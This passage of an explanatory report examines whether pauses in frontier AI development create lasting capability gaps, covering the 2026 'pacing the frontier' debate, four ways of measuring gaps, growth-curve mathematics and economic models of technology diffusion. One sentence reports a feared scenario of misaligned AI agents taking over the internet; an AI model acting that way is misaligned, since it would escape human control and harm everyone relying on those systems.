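# Do temporary pauses in AI development create permanent capability gaps?

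## What a pause is and how a capability gap is measured

A pause in AI development is a period in which a developer or a country temporarily stops raising the capability of its most advanced AI. Supporters want time to make AI systems safer or to write laws for them. Opponents mostly argue that a rival would continue. A rival that continues gains ground during the pause, but it is less clear whether it would later keep that gain, add to it, or lose it as knowledge spreads.

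In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

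In September the chief executive of Anthropic went further. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers who slowed together would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

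Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected the idea of slowing down. Asked about regulation on CNN, he warned that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Beijing also rejected the idea, and its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

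Johnson's prediction holds only if the moratorium lasts longer than China needs to catch up, and it matters in the long run only if the United States cannot regain its lead. He did not say how long the moratorium would last or how large the lead is. He also told reporters that companies were free to slow down on their own. If every American developer did so, the gap with China would change as it would under a law.

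Amodei's position depends on the size of the US lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer on China as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause at once and seek an international deal. If the deal failed, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

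Chinese commentators drew a different conclusion from the same lead. In an interview for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua interpreted the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve that lead. He said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

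### Who stops and who carries on

Much of the debate about pauses conflates cases that have different effects, such as slowing development and halting it. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". When measuring a capability gap, however, slowing and halting differ only in degree. A developer that works at half speed for a year loses as much progress as one that stops for six months, so conclusions about pauses also apply to slowdowns once the lost progress is known.

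The announced length of a pause is a poor guide to that loss. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the rest of Anthropic's research continued, and the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly low.

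A rule that looks milder can cause a longer delay. Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly stronger model to help improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, so the delays add up.

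It also matters who stops. If the leader pauses and the follower continues, the gap narrows, and a long enough pause puts the follower ahead. Johnson had this case in mind. It was already the standard objection in 2023, when a group of forecasters and safety advocates debated a six-month pause. As Scott Alexander put it in *Pause For Thought*, his account of the debate, America would be where it was before the pause, except that China would have caught up.

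If the follower pauses, the gap widens from the first day. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of restraint "dropping out of the race" in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A developer might choose it because it is unwilling to risk a catastrophe itself, even if another developer will. A leader that pauses uses up its lead until its rival catches up, and if it stays paused after that, it falls behind as a paused follower does.

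When both parties pause, neither gains in capability, but chip makers keep producing faster and cheaper chips, so computing power builds up for use when the pause ends. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a compute overhang and expected progress to jump when development resumed. They worried about the jump because sudden progress is harder to control. It can also change the gap between rivals, because the party that has accumulated more chips can advance further.

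In the remaining case, one developer pauses while others in its country continue, as in Anthropic's delay. A country's capability is that of its best developer. If that developer pauses, the country loses at most the developer's lead over the runner-up, which is still advancing. American companies are a few months apart, so one that paused could lose its place among them while the gap between the United States and China barely changed.

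### Spending a lead

The 2023 debate also produced a proposal meant to avoid the loss altogether, the "surgical pause". The leader waits until it is about to build dangerous AI, then stops, uses its lead for safety research, and restarts before anyone overtakes it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It appeals because a single cautious leader can do it without anyone's agreement. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, so the right length for the pause seems to be 1.9999 years.

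That leaves the West about 53 minutes ahead. This calculation works only if the finishing line is just past the point of restart and the first to cross it wins outright. If the race goes on, the West has given up its whole lead and runs level from then on. The proposal also depends on how near dangerous AI is and how far behind the follower is. Its supporters concede that nobody knows either well, and suggest being very conservative about both.

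A pause can also change the follower's speed. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in the same debate, expected researchers to leave for countries that had not paused, and governments there to invest more to leap ahead. If so, the pause would shorten the time the follower needs to catch up. A pause could also lengthen that time, because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy.

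Whether a pause stays one-sided depends on how the rival responds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the usual view, in which no company can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that AI fits this description. In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligent AI and the rival does not, 60 per cent if the rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Your country then has reason to rush if the rival is rushing. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which a better place in the world that follows may not justify. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. Carlsmith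 adds that a government that does not believe in the risk will rush regardless, and a country facing such a rival should plan for a one-sided pause.

### How a follower gains ground

A follower advances partly by its own research and partly by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader through publication, imitation, hiring, copying or theft. Distillation is a form of copying in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder reported that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fake accounts. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. In a policy paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic calls it "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Compute does not spread as knowledge does, because a chip that one company is using is not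 available to another.

If the leader pauses, how far a follower can advance depends on which of these channels it uses. A follower that relies mainly on distillation can reach about the leader's level, but then has no better model to learn from. A follower with strong research and its own compute can surpass the leader.

### Four measures of a gap

In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The size of a lead depends on how it is measured, and four measures are in common use. In what follows, L is the leader's capability and F is the follower's.

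- The ratio gap is L divided by F.
- The absolute gap is L minus F, in the same units.
- The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stood still.

In this example, two rivals each double their capability every year, measured in arbitrary units. One is a year behind and, for simplicity, depends only on its own research.

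| Situation | Leader | Follower | Ratio gap | Absolute gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three years on, nobody paused | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Six months on, only the leader paused | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Six months on, only the follower paused | 2.83 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 18 months | 18 months |
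| Six months on, both paused | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 months | 12 months |

After three years without a pause, the absolute gap is eight times as large, but the other measures of the gap are unchanged. The follower is therefore either falling further behind or keeping pace, depending on the measure used.

When only the leader pauses, the follower covers half the distance in six months, but the calendar lag stays at twelve months because the follower is moving at the leader's old speed through points the leader passed a year before. The lag would stay at twelve months until the follower drew level. When both pause, the calendar lag grows from twelve months to eighteen, although neither has moved. After they resume, it returns to twelve once the follower passes the point where the leader paused. So a lag in months, which is how people usually state the distance between AI developers, can mislead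 during a pause.

The two measures can differ because the calendar lag depends on how fast the leader progressed in the past, while the catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will progress from now on. They agree at the start of the table only because both rivals double yearly. Suppose half of the follower's growth rate came from diffusion, so it doubled only every two years once the leader stopped. The calendar lag at the start would still be twelve months, but the catch-up time would be twenty-four. The surgical pause depends on this distinction. "China is two years away" is safe to plan with if it means catch-up time, but if it means calendar lag, the true margin may be longer or shorter.

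Figures comparing the United States and China vary in the same way. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a difference of 2.7 per cent in the overall performance of the two countries' best models. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An analysis reported by The Decoder puts Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to 1. These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The 2.7 per cent is a difference in test scores and depends on how hard the tests are, the months measure time, and the 25 to 1 ratio compares two companies' chip output, which is an input to capability.

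### What "permanent" can mean

In the strictest sense, a gap is permanent if it never closes. The rivals in the table have such a gap as long as both double every year. But if the follower sustained even slightly faster growth than the leader, it would eventually catch up.

A gap can also be permanent for practical purposes if it outlasts the period that matters. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A defender whose protective tools came two years later would have been behind the whole time it needed them, even if it then caught up and stayed level.

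Finally, a gap may have irreversible effects even if it later closes. Amodei (2026) argues against pausing on these grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." A follower cannot undo another state's being first by catching up later. On this view the size of the gap hardly matters, and 53 minutes would be enough. Anyone making this argument then needs to explain what the first to build AI can do that the second cannot reverse. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a marginal advantage in one model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

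## What a fixed delay does under different growth curves

Suppose two developers are equally capable and one pauses for a time τ. Assume for now that neither learns from the other and that the pause does no lasting damage. When the pause ends, the developer resumes where it stopped and follows the same path as its rival, τ later. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t), the follower's is C(t − τ). The same formula applies if the developer was ahead when it paused, but τ is then the length of the pause minus its original lead.

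With a fixed delay of τ, two of the four measures are the same for every growth curve. The calendar lag is τ, because the leader reached the follower's present level τ ago. The catch-up time is also τ, because the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from that level to the leader's present one.

The other two measures depend on the growth curve. The absolute gap is the amount the leader has gained in the last τ, and the ratio gap is the factor by which the leader has multiplied its capability in that time. The natural logarithm of the ratio gap equals the leader's growth rate added up over the last τ. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives the ratio for a poor country that receives the economic benefits of AI some years late.

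So the gap at any date depends on the leader's most recent growth. If a developer paused for six months in 2027, the gap in 2035 would depend on how much the leader had grown in the previous six months, not on how much it grew during the pause. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the blog post that the derivation accompanies, compares this to the Tour de France. Two riders thirty seconds apart on the flat are still thirty seconds apart when the road turns downhill, but the distance between them grows.

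### Why growth curves differ

Many models of AI progress assume that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard equation as dC/dt = kC^p, where C is capability, t is time, and k and p are constants. With p = 0, capability rises by the same amount each month, which is linear growth. With p = 1, it rises by the same percentage each month, which is exponential growth. With p above 1, the percentage itself rises over time, so growth is faster than exponential.

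*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show where these differences could come from. A fixed stock of chips runs AI systems that do AI research, and each system writes one paper a month. Once the systems have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient and the same chips can run twice as many systems. The first doubling needs two papers, so it takes one system two months. The pace of later doublings depends on how much harder each one is than the one before.

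- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.
- If each needs twice as many, every doubling takes two months.
- If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress accelerates.

Now a second developer starts two months late in all three cases. When progress slows, the second developer falls one doubling behind each time the leader doubles, catches up two months later, and stays level for longer each time. When progress is steady, it is always exactly one doubling behind. When progress accelerates, it is five doublings behind after seven and a half months, so the leader is running 32 times as many systems.

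### Exponential growth

If the leader grows at a constant rate g from a starting level of 1, its capability is e^(gt) and the follower's is e^(g(t − τ)). The ratio gap is e^(gτ), which is constant because it doesn't depend on t. The absolute gap is e^(gt)(1 − e^(−gτ)), which grows at the same rate as capability.

With a doubling time of six months, close to Eth and Davidson's estimate for the efficiency of AI software, the figures are as follows.

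| Months since the pause began | Rival that did not pause | After a 6-month pause | After a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | 256 | 128 | 64 |

The six-month pause leaves a permanent ratio of 2, and the twelve-month pause leaves a permanent ratio of 4. Each additional six months of pause would double the ratio again. But the absolute gap left by the six-month pause grows from 2 units to 128 over the three years shown.

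These ratios depend on the doubling time. Latham-Proença cites two estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how quickly the length of software task that AI agents can complete has grown. It doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but about every 131 days when measured only from 2023. A six-month pause creates a gap in task length of a factor of 1.9 at the slower rate and 2.6 at the faster rate.

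### Slower growth and ceilings

Under linear growth, a delay matters less and less over time. If two developers each gain one unit a month and one pauses for six months, it falls six units behind and stays there. If both started at 10, the ratio between them is 1.6 when the pause ends (16 against 10). Five years after the pause began, it is 1.09 (70 against 64), and it continues to fall towards 1.

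When growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, a fixed delay produces an absolute gap that widens over time and a ratio that shrinks. Ord's example is p = ½, which makes capability grow with the square of time. If a leader's capability is t² after t months and a follower is six months behind, then after one year the leader has 144 units and the follower has 36, a ratio of 4 and an absolute gap of 108. After five years they have 3,600 and 2,916, a ratio of 1.23 and an absolute gap of 684.

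If growth levels off, both gaps eventually close. Ord gives the usual equation, dC/dt = kC − kC²/K, where K is the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential while C is small and slows toward zero as C approaches K, so the curve is S-shaped. The table shows two rivals six months apart on such a curve, with an initial doubling time of six months.

| Leader, % of ceiling | Follower, % of ceiling | Ratio gap | Absolute gap, percentage points |
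|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 81.8 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| 99 | 98.0 | 1.01 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls from the start, but the absolute gap widens until the leader is a little past halfway. The leader takes about 38 months to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. A gap that eventually closes can therefore stay wide for years, and it is effectively permanent if those are the years that matter.

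The gap also closes only if both rivals have the same ceiling. Ord lists several things that could stop progress well short of any ultimate limit on intelligence, including a lack of training data in some fields and the limits of current kinds of chip or algorithm. He adds that an explosion of AI progress might stall because of limits in the AI that started it, and that such explosions need not all end at the same level. Rivals with different chips or data could level off at different levels of capability, and that gap would then remain.

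### Accelerating growth

For growth that accelerates, write the exponent p as 1 + b, with b above zero, and choose units so that k = 1. The equation dC/dt = C^(1+b) has a standard solution, which Smith and Moore set as a calculus exercise. Moving all the C terms to one side and integrating gives C^(−b) = b(T − t), where T is a constant. Hence

C = 1 / [b(T − t)]^(1/b).

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and C rises without limit. T is the date at which the formula diverges. A follower delayed by τ is on the same curve, but its own date is T + τ, so the ratio gap is

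((T − t + τ) / (T − t))^(1/b).

With b = 1 and a six-month delay, the ratio is 1.25 when T is 24 months away, 2 when T is six months away, and 7 when T is one month away. The delay stays at six months, but the leader achieves more in each successive six months.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate growth in AI research carried out by AI itself, using b = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. They stress that their figures are not forecasts. These values put T about 16.7 months away. If one of two evenly matched rivals paused at that point for six months, the ratio gap would be 3.1 when the pause ended, 8.4 a year after it began, and 51 after 15 months. With steady exponential growth at the initial rate, the gap would stay at 2.5 after the pause ended.

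### Why no real process follows the curve to its end

A growing quantity can reach infinity at a finite date if its doubling time shrinks fast enough. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population that first doubles in 34.65 years, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. The population would double infinitely many times, and so become infinite, within 69.3 years. Since no population can be infinite, the pattern has to break before then.

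The best-known prediction of this kind dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the formula gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

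Population growth began to slow well before the totals showed it. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a later date of 2052, give or take ten years, and noted that the growth rate had peaked in 1970, about 80 years earlier. This matters for rivals in AI because the largest ratios occur in the last stretch of the curve. With b = 1, the ratio passes 2 only when the time left before T is shorter than the delay. If growth departs from the formula before then, the ratio never reaches 7.

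Ord gives two reasons to expect AI to depart from a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. First, capability may reach a ceiling. Second, each round of AI improving AI takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite however large the steps. Some rounds are very short, such as rewriting the software around a model, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Better pretraining takes months, and new chip-making technology takes decades. Li and colleagues similarly find that, in their model, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents capability from becoming infinite at a finite date.

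The ratio gap can still become very large. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on. His formula for this pattern, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, stays finite at every date, but the leader has 1.7 times the capability of a rival one month behind after six months, 3.2 times after a year and 10 times after two years.

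Ord thinks a plausible path has several phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles at a faster exponential rate and finally levels off. If a six-month delay arises in the first phase, when capability doubles every six months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that fully automated research would double the efficiency of AI software every one or two months. If capability as a whole doubled that fast, the same delay would produce a ratio of 8 to 64, so the gap left by a pause could grow years later without another pause. If both rivals then levelled off at the same ceiling, the ratio would fall back to 1.

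The ratio can also fall without a ceiling if the leader's growth slows to its earlier rate. Coefficient Giving calls this future "the fade" and contrasts it with a plateau, in which growth stays high everywhere. In its central scenario, AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, and poor countries receive this boost ten years late. Under a plateau, their incomes end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, and stay there. Latham-Proença writes that the model "contains no force that closes" the gap. Under the fade, poor countries still have the boost after the leaders have lost it, so the gap closes.

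A developer would find it hard to know in advance which part of the curve it was on. In Li and colleagues' model, research breakthroughs arrive at random, so the date of divergence is uncertain even when every parameter is known. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining, so the forecast never gets more precise relative to that time.

### The choice of scale

All of these results depend on the units of C, and AI capability has no agreed units. Ord uses chess to show the problem. Statisticians can assign each player a strength, defined so that a player with twice an opponent's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, multiplied by a constant.

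Suppose two chess programs double in strength every six months, and a pause has put one six months behind. The leader is always twice as strong, and the absolute gap in strength keeps growing. In Elo ratings, each doubling adds about 120 points, so the same progress is a straight line and the gap stays at about 120 points. The ratio between the two ratings shrinks, from 1.12 when they are 1,120 and 1,000 to 1.04 when they are 3,120 and 3,000.

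The programs can also be scored by the percentage of games they win against an opponent that never improves. The odds of winning double every six months, which produces the S-shaped curve in the table above. When the leader wins 50 per cent of its games, the follower wins 33 per cent, and when the leader wins 99 per cent, the follower wins 98. The gap closes both in percentage points and as a ratio. The same pause therefore leaves a gap that grows, stays constant or disappears, depending only on how performance is measured.

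A scale with a maximum can hide acceleration. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between failures rises towards infinity at some date, while the percentage of answers it gets right rises to 100 over the same period. A delayed rival falls further behind until that date when measured by time between failures, but almost catches up when measured by percentage correct. A logarithmic scale still shows acceleration, because the gap on it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two systems and so widens whenever that ratio grows.

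The calendar lag and the catch-up time avoid this problem because they depend only on when each rival reached a given level, and any scale that ranks systems in the same order gives the same answer. But a six-month lag does not show how much more the leader can do. Measuring that requires choosing a scale, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

### When the pause also lowers later growth

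So far we have assumed that a pause only shifts the follower's curve to the right. This is optimistic for the developer that pauses, because a company with no new models to sell may lose revenue, and its researchers and investors may move to the rival. If its capabilities then grow more slowly than they would have without the pause, it will fall behind by more than the length of the pause.

Suppose the capabilities of two rival developers double every six months until one developer pauses for six months. After the pause, its capabilities double every seven months, while its rival's still double every six.

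| Years since the pause ended | Ratio gap, pure delay | Ratio gap, slower growth | Calendar lag, slower growth | Catch-up time, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 7.7 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 9.4 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 2 | 5.4 | 14.6 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 2 | 14.5 | 23.1 months | 27 months |

The ratio now doubles every three and a half years, without limit. After the first doubling it reaches 4, the ratio that a twelve-month pause would have left if growth had fully recovered. From then on, the lasting effect on growth accounts for more of the gap than the pause itself.

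This happens only if the slower growth lasts. If the paused developer returned to a six-month doubling time after two years, the ratio would stop growing at 3.0 and the calendar lag at 9.4 months, as if the pause had been longer.

There is some historical support for the more pessimistic case, at least for countries. Rasmus Andersen, who writes about AI and growth, objected in a comment on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post that poor countries have often failed to complete the leader's growth curve. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Coefficient Giving accepts that assuming a pure delay is probably too optimistic, because weak infrastructure, conflict or poor institutions could leave poor countries with permanently lower growth. These causes have little to do with a company or rich country pausing AI development for six months,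 so the comparison shows that a gap can persist, but not that a pause would cause one.

Under accelerating growth, a delayed rival grows more slowly than the leader at every date because it is at an earlier point on the curve, so slower growth after a pause is not in itself evidence of damage. With b = 1, a leader six months from T grows at about 17 per cent a month, while a follower six months behind on the same curve grows at about 8 per cent. Detecting damage would require comparing their growth rates at the same level of capability.

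### When inputs keep growing during the pause

A pause may also set a developer back by less time than it lasts. Eth and Davidson divide AI progress into two sources, more computing power and better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data and compute for experiments as possible limits on software progress. A developer that stops improving its models can keep acquiring chips and collecting data to use when it resumes.

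Suppose a fraction f of growth comes from inputs that keep accumulating during the pause, and that the developer can use them fully as soon as the pause ends. The developer then recovers that fraction of the lost progress at once. Under exponential growth, a pause of length τ is equivalent to a delay of (1 − f)τ, and the ratio gap is e^(g(1 − f)τ).

Eth and Davidson guess that AI software doubles in effectiveness about four times a year, and note that the computing power used to train the largest systems has doubled about twice a year since 2010. Together that makes about six doublings a year, a third of them from compute. A developer that pauses for six months forgoes three doublings but regains the one from compute when it resumes. By this rough calculation, it ends up behind by a factor of 4 instead of 8, or four months instead of six.

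This is close to the best case. New chips do not yield a better model until the developer has trained one on them, which can take months. The developer must also keep paying for chips while it has no better models to sell, which it may be unable to do if the pause has reduced its revenue.

The table below shows the result for each curve when the rivals do not learn from each other. In all but the last two rows, the pause only delays the follower.

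| Growth curve | Ratio gap | Absolute gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Falls towards 1 | Constant | τ | τ |
| Between linear and exponential | Falls towards 1 | Grows | τ | τ |
| Exponential | Constant at e^(gτ) | Grows exponentially | τ | τ |
| The same exponential on a logarithmic index | Falls towards 1 | Constant | τ | τ |
| Accelerating | Grows | Grows | τ | τ |
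| Levelling off at a shared ceiling | Falls to 1 | Widens, then closes | τ | τ |
| Exponential, slower after the pause | Grows without limit | Grows | Lengthens | Lengthens |
| Exponential, with inputs that accumulate during the pause | Constant, below e^(gτ) | Grows, but is smaller | Shorter than τ | Shorter than τ |

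## What growth economics says about followers

The calculations so far leave out diffusion. Economists have studied it for decades, because most countries get most of their technology from abroad. Many of their models imply that the effects of a pause wear off.

The idea goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) argues that a latecomer may develop differently, including at a different speed, "by the very virtue of its backwardness". Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future, which Gerschenkron considered a half-truth. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) explains that we can expect latecomers to develop faster because they can adopt what others have already invented, while countries at the technological frontier have to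 invent.

### Learning that speeds up with distance

Nelson and Phelps (1966) put this into equations in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new techniques earlier, and Nelson and Phelps wanted to know what that meant for growth. They distinguished T, the technology a country would have if every known technique spread instantly, from A, the technology it actually uses. T grows at a constant rate λ.

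Nelson and Phelps's first model is a pure delay, A(t) = T(t − w), in which better education shortens the lag w. The same formula describes a paused developer that learns nothing from its rival. Nelson and Phelps thought the model unrealistic because the lag stays the same no matter how much there is to gain from techniques not yet in use.

In their second model, the follower closes the gap at a rate φ:

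dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Dividing by A gives the follower's growth rate, φ(T/A − 1), which is higher the further behind it is. A distant follower therefore gains on the frontier, but slows down as it approaches. To see where it ends up, write a for A/T, the follower's level as a share of the frontier. Then

da/dt = φ − (φ + λ)a

The share settles at φ/(φ + λ), and any departure from that value shrinks at the rate φ + λ. In the long run the follower grows at the same rate as the frontier but stays below it.

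Suppose the frontier doubles every year, so that λ is 0.69, and φ is 1 a year, which means a follower would close 63 per cent of the gap in a year if the frontier stood still. Because the frontier keeps moving, the follower settles at 59 per cent of the frontier, about nine months behind. If the follower then pauses for six months, it drops to 42 per cent, or 15 months behind. When it resumes, it has more to learn, so at first it doubles every six months instead of every twelve. It recovers half of the lost share in five months.

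| Time since the follower's pause ended | Lag after a 6-month pause | Lag after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 months | 21.1 months |
| 1 year | 10.1 months | 10.8 months |
| 2 years | 9.3 months | 9.4 months |
| 3 years | 9.1 months | 9.2 months |

Under a pure delay, the lag would have stayed at 15 or 21 months. Here the follower returns to the nine-month lag it had before the pause. Even the absolute difference between its level and the level it would have reached without the pause disappears, halving about every eight months although the frontier keeps growing.

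The lasting gap therefore depends on how fast the follower learns (φ), not on how long it paused. With φ at 2 the follower would settle five months behind, and with φ at 0.5 it would settle 15 months behind. Halving the speed of learning widens the gap permanently, while a six-month pause widens it only temporarily. In this model, a pause has a permanent effect only if it lowers φ, for instance because the researchers who could understand and reproduce the rival's work have left.

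If the frontier stops advancing (λ = 0), the model predicts that the gap shrinks towards zero. In the example, a six-month stop lifts the follower from 59 to 75 per cent of the frontier, and the follower slips back towards 59 per cent once the frontier moves again. So a leader that paused would regain its old lead over a follower that only learns from it.

### When distance makes learning harder

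Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, add the follower's own research and apply the model to countries. With L for the leader's level, F for the follower's and r for the growth that the follower's own research produces, the follower grows at

r + φ(L/F − 1)

A follower that also does its own research settles at φ/(φ + λ − r) of the leader's level, where φ is the rate at which it closes the gap by learning from the leader, λ is the leader's growth rate, and r is the growth rate from the follower's own research. If r is half of λ, the follower in the example settles five months behind the leader instead of nine.

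They then compare this with a second formula, which economists call logistic diffusion:

r + φ(1 − F/L)

For a follower at 90 per cent of the leader's level, the two brackets are almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.10. At 10 per cent they are 9 and 0.9. The first bracket grows without limit as the follower falls behind, but the second never exceeds 1, so with the second bracket diffusion adds at most φ to the follower's growth. If φ + r is greater than λ, the follower settles at (φ + r − λ)/φ of the leader's level. If φ + r is less than λ, the follower's level falls towards zero as a share of the leader's.

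Which formula applies depends on how much it costs to copy old technology. In a 1997 model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, imitation becomes almost free for a country that is far enough behind, and every follower ends up growing as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel show that the logistic formula follows if the cost of imitation can't fall below some minimum. Such a minimum could exist if advanced technology doesn't suit a poor country, for example because it needs machinery or skills that the country lacks.

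With φ at 1 and yearly doubling, a logistic follower that does no research of its own settles about 20 months behind instead of nine. It also recovers slowly after a pause, with the excess in the ratio gap taking 27 months to halve. If φ is only 0.6, it keeps falling behind, by 1.6 months a year in the long run. Whether a follower meets the condition for keeping up depends on φ, r and λ, not on where it starts. If it does, it recovers from any distance, but takes longer from further behind.

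To find out which formula fits, Benhabib and Spiegel studied 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured productivity as the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain, and used average years of schooling to stand for the ability to learn and innovate. They estimated a general equation with a parameter that equals −1 for the first formula and 1 for the logistic one. The results weakly favour the logistic formula. The main estimates of the parameter were 2.3 and 3.2, neither significantly different from 1, but both are significantly above zero only at the 10 per cent level. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, they could not rule out zero.

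From these estimates they calculated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is only limited support for the threshold, because it was estimated from the same growth figures it is meant to predict. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger remained below it.

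### Convergence clubs

In economics, a convergence club is a group of countries whose growth rates converge with each other but not with those of other countries. In Howitt's *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, membership depends on doing research. Each successful innovation brings one of a country's industries up to the world frontier, so research is also how a country learns from others. If its industries innovate at a rate i, the country settles at i/(i + λ) of the frontier, the same expression as before with i in place of φ. Where research is unprofitable, i is zero and the country does not grow.

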